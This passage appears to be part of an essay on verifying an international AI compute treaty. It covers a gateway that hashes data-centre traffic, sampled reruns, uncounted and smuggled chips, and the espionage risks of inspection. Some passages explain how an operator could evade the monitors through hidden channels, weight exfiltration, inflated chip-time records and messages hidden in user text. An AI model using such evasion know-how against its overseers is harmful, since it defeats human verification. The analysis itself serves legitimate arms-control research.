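One of the more detailed designs concerns the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, want a foreign monitor to be able to check this traffic later without reading it at the time. They use hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of the data. Nobody can work back from a hash to the original contents. In a full inspection, the process would work as follows:

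1. Inspectors watch the building and confirm that every connection to the outside passes through a gateway device.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet that could carry a hidden message, such as arbitrary sequence numbers, and removes patterns in the timing.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the monitor. The operator stores the contents.
4. Later, the monitor selects some of the hashes, and the operator delivers the matching contents to a computing cluster that both sides have secured.
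5. The cluster recalculates the hashes to confirm that these are the original data. It then runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and compares its answers with the recorded outputs.

The gateway design covers the capture of the evidence, and leaves the rerunning and the physical guarding to others.

Rival governments would have trouble agreeing on a processor that both trusted, because a chip's manufacturer can hide a flaw in it that no inspection reliably finds. The design therefore does not require one. A passive splitter divides the light in the optical fibre, so the operator receives a copy of everything that goes to the monitor and can confirm that it consists only of hashes. To produce the random numbers in the second step, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. For example, if the sides chose 7 and 8 and the device added them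 and kept the last digit, the result would be 5, which neither side could have chosen alone.

A tap at the edge of the site is meant to stop the results of secret training from leaving, but it does not stop the operator from training a secret model inside. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. If the operator found a hidden channel that carried 1,000 bits per second, copying the parameters out would take about 170 years. At a million bits per second, it would take 62 days. The tap's value therefore depends on how little hidden traffic gets past it.

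Even the slower channel would be fast enough for a model's answers, since 1,000 bits per second is about 20 words of plain English a second. An operator could leave the secret model in the building and send out what it wrote. Cankaya and colleagues also leave open the problem of messages hidden in users' ordinary text, which could carry instructions to the model. They plan to add more taps between the machines inside the cluster, which would capture some of the computation.

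The gateway exists only as a design. By one estimate, a demonstration version would cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Optical splitters are standard parts, and other researchers have used ordinary network switches to build devices that rewrite packets. But nobody has shown that the complete system works at a site with 100,000 chips, where a single connection may carry millions of packets a second.

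### Recomputing a sample

The monitor would rerun only a sample of the declared jobs. Suppose an operator with 100,000 H100-equivalents spends 8% of the year's chip time on the reference run and hides it by inventing records for that time. If the monitor picks records in proportion to their declared chip time and can recognise every invented one, 28 reruns give a 90% chance of catching at least one. Shavit's sampling of chips uses the same arithmetic.

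Small rounding differences between chips are a bigger problem for inference, because one can change the next word a model writes, after which the rerun diverges from the original. Tolerating these differences may let a cheat hide information in them, but rejecting them will lead to accusations against honest operators. Making reruns match closely enough is one of the problems the gateway design leaves to other researchers.

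An operator could also declare only real jobs but overstate the chip time they used. Suppose its permitted work needs 92,000 chip-years and it reports 100,000. A rerun would confirm the outputs, and a power meter would show busy chips throughout. The only sign of the false claim would be lower utilisation, about 37% instead of 40%. INTELLECT-1's utilisation varied by more than that for innocent reasons.

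To catch this, the monitor would have to know, to within a few per cent, how fast each job could have run on that cluster. Baker and his co-authors list this as an open research problem. A tap between the chips might catch the extra work more directly, but the monitor would then have to check that the cluster's internal traffic matches only the declared jobs, which they also list as an open problem.

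*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft published to invite corrections from specialists, predicts that checking only totals, such as a model's training FLOP, will not be enough. If so, even a treaty that simply limits compute may require monitors to examine the code and data behind the number.

### The chips that nobody has counted

All of these checks begin with a list of chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project expects 98.5% of existing chips to be located. If the two governments achieved that, 225,000 of the 15 million H100-equivalents in the first estimate for late 2025 would still be missing, enough to finish the reference run in about 13 days.

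In its own analysis, the project estimates with 80% confidence that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the agreement, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A loss of 1.5% is slightly beyond the pessimistic end of that range. But the scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so even 0.1% would be 200,000, enough to finish the reference run in about two weeks.

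American export controls offer a rough test of how well governments keep track of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a middle estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025, or 3.3% of the 20 million sold worldwide by then. It finds evidence in indictments and news investigations for almost 300,000, less than half of that estimate. The test is somewhat unfair to Plan A, because China had no reason to help enforce American controls, whereas under a treaty it would have agreed to inspections, though a government that intended to cheat would have just as little reason to help.

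The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. It accepts that a secret programme might keep some chips, but says such a programme would probably fail. In a passage quoted by a reader on the project's blog, it puts the chance that the programme would both stay hidden and advance fast enough to win at less than 10% in its scenario.

Most of this confidence comes from the difference in size. The scenario gives the secret programme about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while openly monitored AI research has around 100 million, or 200 times as many. The plan also restricts new algorithms, because a secret programme can copy published ideas, unlike chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

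The programme would have to stay secret throughout that time, while detection methods improved. The project places particular hope in AI systems that could examine confidential records and report only whether they had found a violation, and in reliable lie detectors for interviews. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, includes both among the technologies researchers should try to accelerate. Both may be developed, but a state deciding today whether to sign a treaty could not count on them. The project's analysts also disagreed about covert programmes and acknowledge substantial uncertainty about them.

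This reply is reasonable for a treaty meant to prevent a secret programme from overtaking everyone else. It does not work for a fixed compute limit, because a state could use the missing chips to break a 10^26 FLOP limit within a fortnight and still be far behind the leaders. The reply also depends on computing power continuing to matter more than ideas. A commenter on the project's announcement argues that researchers will probably discover an algorithm that can produce an extremely capable AI on modest hardware. The project considers this less likely and would slow such research, but if it happened, a 200-to-1 lead in chips would offer much less protection.

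Another reader objects that China could gain from the agreement simply because it would slow the United States, so a secret programme would be worthwhile even if it never won. This objection seems weaker, because China's open programmes would face the same limits and a secret one would endanger an agreement that, by the objector's own account, was already benefiting China.

### Access and espionage

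More access would help with many of these problems, but Daley argues that it also creates a new one. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say arms control is rare partly because the access needed to check compliance can expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work share a building. It is more serious for a fermenter, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, than for a missile silo, which is separate from civilian activity.

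Daley places AI clusters between these two. They are large and physical, which makes monitoring easier, but the same machines may serve customers, laboratories and spies. To check the size of one training run, a monitor might ask about chip numbers, utilisation and network traffic. From the answers, it could also work out how quickly the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and an adversary could keep the data and later use better software to extract more from it.

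Fear of spying leads the host to withhold data, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand stricter verification, which increases the fear of spying. Daley concludes that a better monitor can make agreement harder to reach. Test-ban negotiators saw something like this in the dispute over hiding tests by setting off explosions in large cavities. The method could work, but opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions under which it would work well, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be to carry out.

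Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means the inspected state should be able to check what a device collected and that it revealed nothing beyond the compliance result. The gateway's optical splitter serves this purpose, as did the equipment that blocked electrical signals from the visitors' cables at nuclear tests. But the nuclear visitors needed one measurement lasting a fraction of a second, while an AI monitor would be connected to some of a country's most valuable companies for years. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, and notes that this is far from doing the same for a whole treaty system facing a hostile state.

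Daley recommends joint technical tests before governments fix their positions. The Group of Scientific Experts did this for nuclear testing, spending two decades on ideas that later became part of the IMS. He thinks AI would need much shorter rounds, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises. Chinese and Western researchers have started to write about the subject together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. They acknowledge that some mechanisms are more mature than others and call for testing with public authorities and industry.

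One such test could be modeled on the Joint Verification Experiment. Each state would carry out a training run of known size at a site of its choice and let the other's experts install their taps and meters. The experts would estimate the total FLOP, and the hosts would examine everything the equipment had recorded. Both sides would learn how far off the estimates were and how much confidential information had leaked. To test whether they could detect chips missing from the register, the two states would need a different exercise, in which the hosts hid a cluster and the visitors tried to find it.
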